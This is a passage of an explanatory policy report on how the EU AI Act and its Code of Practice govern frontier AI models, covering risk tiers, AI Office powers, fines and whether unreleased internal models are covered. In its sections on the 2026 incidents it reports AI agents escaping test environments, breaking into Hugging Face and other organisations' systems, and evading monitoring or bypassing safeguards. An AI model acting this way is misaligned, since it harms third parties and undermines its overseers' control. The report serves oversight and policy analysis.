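The deadlines are strict, but a provider can meet them only for incidents it hears about. It may never learn what happened on a customer's computer, especially if the customer downloaded the model. The Code therefore requires providers to search sources such as news reports and incident databases, and to tell customers and users how to report incidents.

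Under Commitment 10, a provider keeps detailed records of the model, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years after release. It also publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information. The public may therefore see much less than the AI Office does.

### Companies choose their own limits

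Velda placed the boundary between tiers 1 and 2 at eight hours. If it had chosen 15 hours, the same model with the same test results and margin would have stayed in tier 1, and Velda could have released it without filters. Velda could also have achieved this by keeping the boundary at eight hours and using a smaller margin. A company under pressure from a competitor has a reason to do either, and the Code contains no figure that would prevent it.

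Some politicians who had worked on the AI Act thought the Code's final text had become too lenient. According to the IAPP, a group of members of the European Parliament alleged that the Commission had allowed late changes that removed public transparency provisions and weakened provisions on assessing and reducing risk. One of them, Brando Benifei, who was among Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, also argued that after such concessions, companies had no excuse for failing to follow the Code.

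The best argument for letting companies choose is that nobody knows the right figures yet. If officials had fixed a cyber threshold in July 2025, it would probably have been out of date within a year. Companies also know their own models better than officials do. Their choice is limited, because they must justify their tiers to the AI Office, keep to the state of the art and interpret the Code in light of its purpose. If most companies require filters at eight hours, one that waits until 15 hours will have to explain why.

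This defence depends on the AI Office comparing the reports and challenging outliers. Otherwise, the requirement to give reasons would mostly lead providers to write better justifications rather than set better limits. Fixed limits for every risk would be premature, but the Office could publish the range of limits in use without naming the companies. A provider at the lenient end would then find it harder to claim that it followed common practice.

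### Whether benchmarks measure the danger

Assigning a model to the right risk tier depends on good tests. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, argues that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk. A model may do worse than its rivals on general tests and still provide effective help with a cyberattack. Vanschoren recommends supplementing capability tests with safety benchmarks, which measure whether a model produces harmful answers or behaves dangerously.

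Those benchmarks have their own problems. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, but notes that many test only a narrow point or use questions written by an AI model, which can be unreliable. Tests for cyberattacks are quite mature, while those for harmful manipulation are at an early stage. A fixed set of questions can also miss unforeseen dangers, and skilled attackers may find ways around whatever it measures.

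Vanschoren's study is about how to classify models and uses the third draft of the Code, so some of its criticism no longer applies. The final Code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and its tiers for cyber offence would normally be based on hacking ability, regardless of the model's general scores.

Providers must define risk tiers by what a model can do, and may leave out what it tends to do. This is the cautious choice for cyber offence, because an attacker may be able to remove a model's reluctance to help but cannot easily give it skills it lacks. It is less satisfactory for loss of control, because two models may be equally able to evade supervision but differ in whether they ever try.

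The weakness of benchmarks matters most for models that count as "similarly safe or safer". To qualify, a model must score no higher than an older reference model, within a negligible margin, on "light-weight" benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities. The provider must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur and know of no difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. A model that qualifies needs no external evaluation for that risk. A misleading result on a light-weight benchmark could therefore exempt a provider from the more thorough evaluation that would have exposed the error. The Code requires a wide safety margin for this comparison, but the provider again decides how wide it should be.

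### Judgements that look like technical details

Even a sound test requires choices that science cannot settle. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives three recent examples:

- When GPT-6 Astra refused a task in tests of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success. This avoids underestimating the model but may overestimate it.
- OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway and treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard.
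- Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, it committed itself to having outside evaluators inside the company.

The way a tester counts refusals can determine a model's tier. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 hacking tasks, fails 35 and refuses 25. Its score is 65% if refusals count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and 53% (40 of 75) if the tester leaves them out. If the higher tier starts at 60%, only the first method would put the model in it.

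Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's development and use where such judgements are unavoidable. Providers would have to state what they decided at each point and on what principle, but the Office would not prescribe the answer. It could then compare companies and question those that regularly differ from the rest. She wants the next revision of the Code to include this.

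Providers could object that they already disclose most of this. All three examples come from public sources, and the Model Report must describe how testers scored each evaluation, which would cover the treatment of refusals. A new form might also just add standard legal language. But it is hard to compare companies' choices when one company reports a choice on page 140 and another describes it differently or omits it as a technical detail. A common list would make comparison easier. The AI Office could start with the few choices that most affect which tier a model falls into, and extend the list if companies' answers prove useful.

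### Who signed, and what refusal means

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 companies and organisations have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Many of the others are smaller firms for which only the transparency and copyright chapters are currently relevant. The experts who led the drafting assumed the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

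*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work lines up with the Code. Such a statement shows how a company understands its commitments, but only the AI Office has access to the full reports that could confirm what the company says.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It has therefore accepted the Code's approach to systemic risk, but must show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

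Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Code does contain much that Article 55 doesn't mention, including the two-day deadline and the rules on company boards. One reply is that a voluntary code can be more specific than the law because a company may comply by another route. DeepSeek is also missing from the list of signatories, but that doesn't prove it refused to sign.

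A provider may refuse to sign the Code, but it still has all the duties in Article 55. That article requires a provider that follows neither a code nor a harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Commission's guidelines suggest that such a provider compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. Meta, for instance, could use a method other than tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, but it would have to show that the method meets the Act's requirements.

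The European Commission has also announced closer scrutiny of companies that don't sign the Code. This is partly because officials know less about a provider that doesn't send them the Code's regular reports, so they are likely to request more documents and more access to its models. Such a company has more freedom in how it manages risk, but it has to persuade the Commission that its method is adequate, and it risks a fine if it fails.

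## How the AI Office supervises and sanctions providers

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers, test their models, order changes and prepare fines. The European Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", informal talks about how a provider assesses and reduces risk, and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Officials held such talks for a year before the formal powers took effect.

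Talks are often quicker, since an engineer can explain an odd test result in an afternoon, while a formal answer has to go through lawyers. But a provider can skip the talks or bring only the documents that suit it, so the value of the talks depends on what the Office can do next.

### From a request to a withdrawal

The first formal step is a request for information under Article 91. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, list what the provider must send, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the Scientific Panel can propose such a request if at least a third of its members agree, though the AI Office may refuse.

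Under Article 92, the Commission can also test the model itself. Christoph (2026) writes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission can do this when the provider's answers are insufficient or when the Panel has sent a qualified alert, which needs a simple majority of the Panel's members.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can ask for testers to have access to the source code, the model's parameters and the infrastructure that hosts it, at any level available to the provider's own employees. They can also make the provider switch off logs that would record the testing, because the company could otherwise see which questions the testers ask and prepare its next model for those questions.

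The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. To check their independence, it considers shared ownership, staff and resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Christoph thinks few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models, and many of those few have probably worked for the companies that make them.

If the Commission finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can use Article 93 to require the provider to meet its duties, reduce the risk or, in the most extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can first offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding and then close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

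The invented company Velda, whose model V3 was placed in the middle of three risk tiers, illustrates how these powers work together. Suppose an employee reports that V3 has completed a 20-hour attack in an internal test, a result that Velda had told the AI Office would invalidate its case for releasing the model. The Office asks for the test records, and Velda sends only a summary. The Commission then demands access to V3 without its filters, and two outside experts reproduce the result. Velda could offer to limit V3 to approved defenders, as its own rules for the highest tier require, and the Commission could make that commitment binding. If Velda refused, the Commission could order the restriction and begin proceedings for a fine.

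In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens such proceedings. It must have evidence that at first sight points to a breach, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This is the fastest remedy in the rules, but officials can use it only once they know of the danger.

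According to Mondaq, the AI Office can also inspect premises and interview people when it investigates an AI system under its exclusive supervision, such as a model provider's own chatbot. These inspections concern the chatbot, not the model, though the same engineers may well have worked on both.

### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists four grounds for fining the provider of a GPAI model. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently when it:

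- breached its duties under the Act;
- failed to comply with a request for information, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers;
- failed to carry out a measure under Article 93;
- refused access to a model for an evaluation.

The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. These invented companies show the effect:

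| Provider | Turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | €40 million | €1.2 million | €15 million | 37.5% |
| Medium-sized company | €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
| Large company | €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion | 3% |

For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. Relative to turnover, the maximum is highest for small companies, but fines must be proportionate, so a start-up is unlikely to pay the full €15 million for a minor failing. Fast-growing companies benefit because the maximum is based on the previous year's turnover. If a provider's turnover tripled from €5 billion to €15 billion, the maximum would be €150 million, or 1% of its current turnover.

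Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that withhold information or refuse access, but Article 101 contains no such reduction. A lower maximum might make it cheaper for a provider to hide a breach than to admit it.

Some press reports, such as The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, mention fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. That maximum applies to banned practices such as social scoring, not to breaches of model providers' duties.

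Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply and grant access to the file. It must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

For a rich provider, a corrective order may be worse than a fine. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that such orders will outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks the greater threat to companies is having to stop using a system until they can prove it complies.

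### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office first used its powers within a month of getting them, after incidents that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic had then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. According to The Indian Express, both companies informed the Commission before making the incidents public.

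Sources disagree on when the Office sent its first requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is more likely, because his firm represents providers of GPAI models and 29 August was a Saturday. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) says she wrote about the subject that weekend.

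They also disagree on which requests went to "more than 30" companies. Mondaq describes one set of requests on safety and security and another on transparency and copyright, and applies the figure only to the second. Boursorama and AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* apply it to both subjects together. Neither account describes more than 30 companies having to answer questions about systemic risk. Mätzler reports that only providers of models with systemic risk, probably a much smaller group, received the additional questions on Article 55.

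The safety questions covered security, the use of outside experts to test models, and the monitoring of models after release. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. According to Mondaq, the copyright questions went to companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks. The Office therefore used its formal powers on these companies without prior dialogue.

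Mätzler notes that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for AI systems under the Office's exclusive supervision, a company does not have to answer a simple request but risks a fine if it answers and misleads the Office. Model providers may not have the same freedom, because Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request under Article 91 and makes no exception for simple requests.

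### Towards formal proceedings

The companies answered, and the AI Office was still analysing their replies in early November, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon. The Commission has published neither the questions nor the answers. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier argued in October that the rules were working because they had already forced providers to hand over information, according to The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The article says he declined to give details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the replies exposed any serious failings.

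Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both given the AI Office documents voluntarily, and that the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. On 6 November, the Office sent both companies further questions about the summer's incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Office asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved.

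Virkkunen said the Office had received incident reports from the companies but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This weakens the Code's reporting deadlines, which start only when a provider becomes aware of its model's involvement.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) dates the replies to 24 November and reports that each company received two requests. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission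 asked about the incidents in October, but Virkkunen's account is more direct evidence that it asked in November.

By early December 2026, the Commission had not fined any model provider or announced proceedings against one. Opening proceedings would not establish that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law. The Commission could close a case without a fine and reopen it later if, for instance, the company had misled it. The companies could also argue that the incidents happened during research, which the Act partly exempts.

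Enforcement of the Digital Services Act is a rough guide to the likely pace of enforcement against AI providers. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the Act's duties taking effect for the largest platforms, but that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Opening proceedings against AI providers in December or January would be about as quick.

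Politics could slow enforcement. An EU official told AFP, in a report carried by The New Indian Express, that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology. However, Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, notes that the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under its digital competition rules in July. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. The Commission presumably expected such a reaction, so the fine is some evidence that it will act against American firms despite political pressure.

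### Who can report a breach

The Office does not have to rely on what providers tell it. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported the launch of new reporting tools on 31 July, and Help Net Security describes three channels:

- The Whistleblower Tool is for people with inside knowledge, such as a provider's engineers, contractors and compliance staff. They can report anonymously in any EU language, follow the progress of their report and answer questions through a secure inbox.
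- The channel for downstream providers is for companies that build an AI system on someone else's model and suspect that the model's provider has broken its duties. They must give their name, explain their case and, where possible, attach evidence.
- The Complaint Tool is open to any person or organisation, but only for complaints about AI systems that the Office supervises. It is not anonymous, and the Office can pass a complaint on to a national authority.

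The whistleblower channel is the most important for systemic risk, because an employee may know about a failed test long before the company tells officials. The experts who led the drafting of the Code had recommended such a channel. But if only four people saw a test result, their employer may guess who reported it, even if the Office never reveals a name.

Independent researchers also have no formal channel for complaints about model providers. Suppose one of them finds a way to make a frontier model explain how to attack a power grid. She doesn't work with the provider and hasn't built a product on its model, and the Complaint Tool excludes the duties of model providers. She can still write to the AI Office or try to interest a member of the Scientific Panel, but neither is a formal complaint. A channel for independent researchers would be useful because they find many of the weaknesses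 in AI models.

### How the EU waited for Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos could hack so well that it threatened cybersecurity worldwide. The company gave a preview to a small group of mainly American companies so that they could fix weaknesses in their software before a wider release. AISI, the UK government's testing body, also tested the preview that month.

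The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported in May that the Commission had tried for weeks to get access to Anthropic's model without success, while OpenAI was sharing its own model for cybersecurity with the AI Office. At the end of the month, Commission officials planned to travel to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for access in person, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

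The request seemed to work. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that Anthropic would admit ENISA, the EU agency that advises on cybersecurity, to its programme for early testers. ENISA would have been the first EU body to use Mythos, though it has no role in enforcing the rules for AI models.

Eleven days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. On 1 July, the Commission confirmed that ENISA still had no effective access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions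 over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

The EU eventually tested Mythos. AFP reported in October that this had taken months but gave no date, so the EU probably obtained access between July and October. By then, AISI had known for months what the preview could do. An EU official admitted that the same problem could arise again.

The EU has had the power to demand access only since 2 August, and from June the American order also held it back. In *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Pisonero Hernández reports a parliamentary reply in which Virkkunen pointed out that providers would have to grant access from August where necessary.

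The second obstacle could return. If the US government forbids a company to show a model to foreigners and the Commission demands access to it, the company cannot obey both. Even a large fine would not give European officials access to the model. Article 101 lists no exception for orders from another government, but the Commission would have to prove intent or negligence, and a company following its own country's law would have a reasonable defence.

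### A tester without powers and an enforcer short of testers

The UK's AISI had no legal right to Mythos either, although the case makes the UK look better prepared. AISI got access because Anthropic agreed, and Anthropic later released Mythos 5.1 without giving it access first. If AISI finds a danger, it can warn the company and publish its results, but it cannot order the company to add a safeguard or withdraw the model. The AI Office can demand access and act on what it finds, provided it has people who can carry out the tests.

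In March 2026, the Office still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, though it had attracted well-regarded researchers, including one from AISI. The adviser's post later went to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who studies the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the adviser works on innovation and adoption and supports the Office's scientific work on GPAI models, including how to test and evaluate them. For example, he could help officials judge whether a low score means that a model is harmless or that the test was poor. He works for the Office itself, unlike the members of the Scientific Panel, but does not decide cases.

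Published staff numbers count different things, and some are older than they look. The German MEP Axel Voss called the Office massively understaffed in early 2025. In August 2026, the Commission was recruiting for the units that deal with compliance and safety, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The main figures are:

| Date | Number of people | What the number counts | Source |
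|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | About 85 | The whole Office, of whom about 30 worked on implementing the Act | Voss |
| March 2026 | More than 125 | The whole Office, with 35 more planned by the end of the year | Transformer |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | The whole Office, including over 40 in the safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| 31 July 2026 | 38 | Additional people to monitor AI companies | AP |
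| August 2026 | 71 | The compliance and safety units together, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027 | Politis |
| October 2026 | About 125 | The whole Office | The New Indian Express |

The Office probably did not shrink between June and October. The October figure may be out of date, since it matches the one from March, which also appears on the European Commission's page about the Office. The planned and additional posts may also overlap, so adding them could count the same people twice.

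The size of the safety unit is a better guide to supervisory capacity than the Office's total staff, because the Office also promotes European AI and supports research. The Code's drafters expected 5 to 15 providers of the most advanced models. If all of the unit's roughly 40 people supervised them, there would be between three and eight officials for each provider. Those officials would have to read its reports, question its methods, follow up incidents and run tests. Voss put AISI's staff at over 150 in early 2025, all of them working on the safety of advanced AI. That is almost four times the size of the EU's safety unit in June 2026, though AISI's numbers may have changed since.

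Staff numbers also don't measure equipment or experience. AISI needed five months to build its hardest simulated network, even though it had built others before. The Commission is working on its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), but gave no details in September. Until these are ready, it can hire contractors, appoint outside experts or use what others publish. The Scientific Panel could, for example, cite AISI's results in a qualified alert, which would allow the Commission to demand access and check the results.

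The EU's shortage of testers is probably easier to remedy than AISI's lack of legal power. The Commission can recruit within its budget, while AISI would need an Act of Parliament to compel a company. But recruitment is slow, and the people the Office needs can usually earn much more at the companies it supervises. Those companies also release new models every few months, and these need new tests.

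## Whether the rules reach models still in testing or internal use

The AI Office has powers only over models that the AI Act covers. Most duties of model providers depend on "placing on the market", which means first making a model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. But developers often use their most capable models for months before customers can. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives several examples, including OpenAI having GPT-4 available internally for six months before release and Anthropic's staff working with early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during its training. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, estimated in May 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

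Researchers use the term "internal deployment" for a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or without public release. Staff may use the model to draft contracts, write software or build the next model. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models, made training those models more efficient. A hidden fault in a model used to build its successor could affect the successor before anyone outside the company has examined either model.

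### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the breach between 11 and 13 July, during an internal test of hacking ability. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports, citing a UN scientific panel, that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR, which investigated the incident, found that about 700 of them joined the attack.

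At least two models took part. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed "pre-release" model. But OpenAI's technical report, quoted in Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026), attributes the broadest confirmed role to an "internal-only research model". The difference could matter legally because a pre-release model is intended for the market, while an internal-only model may never be released.

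Companies and governments disclosed other cases:

- May: OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The European Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report the AI Act required, according to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.
- 30 July: Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in tests dating back to April.
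- 18 September: Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.
- 23 September: Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government portal for health statistics in June. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) adds that OpenAI reported further incidents, involving US federal agencies, a few days later.

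Fladgate also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents had exceeded acceptable bounds. These include cases where agents evaded monitoring or bypassed safeguards, so the figure is not a count of break-ins.

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, said the conditions for a loss of control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". But the companies were running tests, and the AI Act exempts much testing.

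### The legal texts

Three provisions favour the view that unreleased models are outside the law:

- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on models and systems until a provider places them on the market or puts them into service. Putting into service means supplying an AI system for first use, including for the provider's own use in the Union.
- Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of a GPAI model any model "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".
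- Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that someone develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to collect data and check that the system meets the rules. An agent's accidental escape into a company's network doesn't fit this definition well, even though the network is real.

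ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* contains arguments for both sides. A model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The duties do not apply if the provider uses the model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but GPAI models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission concludes in its published answers that the exception for internal processes does not cover a model with systemic risk.

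The next sentence of the recital complicates this, because it excludes models that a company uses before release for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. Only a GPAI model can be a GPAI model with systemic risk. If a laboratory prototype is not yet a GPAI model under Article 3(63), the statement that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the obligations does not cover it, however dangerous it is. *Recital 97* ends by adding only that a provider must comply once it places such a model on the market.

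Other provisions concern a model's whole life cycle. Article 55 and the Code of Practice cover risks from a model's development, release and use, and Article 52 can require a provider to notify the Commission before training begins. The Commission told Soares that providers' duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

Pistillo separates two easily confused questions. The first is whether the Act's duties for a covered model extend back to its development. The second is whether the Act covers a model that its developer only ever uses internally. The life-cycle provisions are good evidence on the first question, but they don't settle the second because they assume that the Act covers the model.

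### The case for a gap

Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, and three other members of the European Parliament warn of "legislative gaps". According to The New Indian Express, they say the current rules do not cover research, testing or development and so leave Europeans "unprotected". But Benifei also told Soares that the AI Office can demand access to models, require safeguards and recall dangerous models, though he was referring to models on the EU market.

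The strongest argument that the rules do not cover unreleased models rests on how the Act's definitions build on one another. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains that the duties fall on a "provider", that a provider is someone who places a model on the market, and that the definition of the model itself excludes research before that point. On this reading, a company has no duties for a model it has not released. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels quoted by Soares, likewise describes the Act as product legislation, and says there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

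Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, argues that the AI Act generally does not cover internal research models or tests before release. Huijts also argues that the DSA, the law on online platforms, does little to fill the gap, because an internal model is not part of a platform's service. If AI agents escaped from a developer's laboratory and flooded a social network with fraudulent messages, the network might have to deal with the messages, but the DSA would not require the developer to secure its laboratory.

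Legislators elsewhere have addressed internal use directly. Pistillo notes that California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from their own use of frontier models. Illinois lists development among the activities that bring a model under its AI safety law, according to Huxiu, although the main disclosure duties in both states still depend on deployment. A company could argue that European legislators deliberately left similar wording out of the AI Act.

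### The case that the Act already applies

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier rejects the lawmakers' claim. He told AFP that the Commission can enforce the law against any provider from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. His examples included cyberattacks and biological or chemical misuse. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen also said repeatedly at a summit in Dublin in October that the existing Act was sufficient.

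Regnier's condition is hard to find in the Act, though it makes practical sense, since officials have little reason to intervene in an experiment that harms nobody. The definition of systemic risk includes an effect on the Union market, but Article 2(8) contains no rule that the exclusion ends when a test goes wrong. His statement is also narrower than what the Commission told Soares, because duties that begin with the training run cannot depend on a later accident. The two statements are compatible if the duties apply throughout and the Commission plans to enforce them only after serious incidents. In that case, the Commission's position depends on the life-cycle provisions.

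Pistillo argues in more detail for covering internal deployment. To do useful work inside a company, a model needs tools, access to files and a way to receive instructions, and the model combined with these is an AI system. If the company's staff in the Union use that system, the company has put it into service "for own use in the Union". Under recital 97, the model then counts as placed on the market. Article 2(8) does not conflict with this because it applies only before the company starts using the system.

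Pistillo also considers a broader argument, that any use of a model in the company's own business counts as placing it on the market. The Commission's guidelines list use for "internal processes" among their examples. But he admits that this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the term and would almost erase its difference from putting into service. He finds the argument about systems more persuasive, but it depends on a recital, because Article 2(1) mentions only placing on the market for models. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it.

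A company could also claim that building better AI is scientific research, which Article 2(6) exempts. Pistillo replies that the legislators distinguished scientific from "product-oriented" research in recital 25, and he uses the EU's chemicals law to explain the difference. Under that law, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By analogy, training a small model to behave deceptively so that researchers can study it would be scientific, but using an agent to run a company's chips more efficiently would not.

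The comparison is imperfect, as Pistillo acknowledges. CERN's particle collider is enormous but still scientific, and EU data protection law counts technological development and privately funded work as scientific research. The word "sole" in Article 2(6) is a more reliable limit than scale. A frontier developer that sells its models would struggle to show that an agent helping to build the next one has no commercial purpose.

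### Three test cases

The invented company Velda, whose model V3 is already on sale, can illustrate where these readings lead to different results.

**A model that is never released.** Velda trains a research model, R1, that it never intends to sell. R1 escapes during its first hacking test and damages a Belgian software firm. Velda has used R1 only for research, so the exclusions in Articles 2(8) and 3(63) fit it well. Even Pistillo's argument would not bring R1 under the Act, because Velda has not yet put it to work internally. Regnier's reading would, but in this case it has the least support in the Act's text.

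The result could change if Velda's engineers in Paris had been using R1 every day to write code for Velda's products. R1 would then be part of a working system, and research would no longer be its sole purpose. If only staff in California used it, Velda would have a better defence. But the Act can also apply to a system outside the Union if people in the Union use its output, for instance if the Paris office received the code.

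Even if the Act applied, the AI Office could not withdraw R1 from the market, because the model had never entered it. The office would instead have to order Velda to reduce the risk, for example by keeping the model away from the internet. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin, who suggested the internet restriction to Soares, wants regulators to clarify in advance what they can require. He also points out that a company can simply say it has shut down one model and is using another.

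OpenAI describes its internal-only model as a research model, which supports excluding it from the rules, but a company's label doesn't settle the question. OpenAI's case would be weaker if its staff had also used the model for ordinary work in Europe before July.

Suppose Velda's new model V4 escapes in May and Velda releases it in September. The Act clearly applies from the release onward. Velda must account for the escape in its risk assessment, and the AI Office can demand the test records. Pandit, who sees gaps in liability, agrees that developers must have dealt with safety risks by the time a model reaches the market.

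Velda's poor security in May was itself a breach if the duties cover a model's whole life cycle, but not if they begin only at release. Article 52 supports the life-cycle reading, because a duty to notify the Commission before training would make little sense if the Act did not apply until release.

The second view also has a drawback, because it makes the legality of Velda's conduct in May depend on a decision in September. Velda may not know in May whether it will release V4, and cancelling the release could remove the breach. This is a realistic possibility, since Fladgate reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model at the end of September over safety concerns. A better rule would be based on the company's plans at the time. If Velda was training V4 to sell it, its duties should apply from then on, even if it later changed its mind. The Commission's statement about the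 training run is consistent with this approach, but the courts have not ruled on it.

**An unreleased successor of a model on sale.** Velda trains V3 further to produce V3.5, which escapes before release. The Commission treats everything from one large training run as the same model, so V3.5 is a new version of a model already on the market, and Velda can't rely on the exclusion for activity before release. If V3.5 came from a new training run, it would be a new model and Velda could rely on the exclusion. Either version of V3.5 might look identical to customers and pose the same danger, and only Velda has the training records that distinguish them.

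The Commission has a stronger case on the Hugging Face incident than the dispute about internal models suggests. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in the EU in July, testing it was not an activity "prior to" its placing on the market. OpenAI would have had duties for that model, whatever the status of the other model involved.

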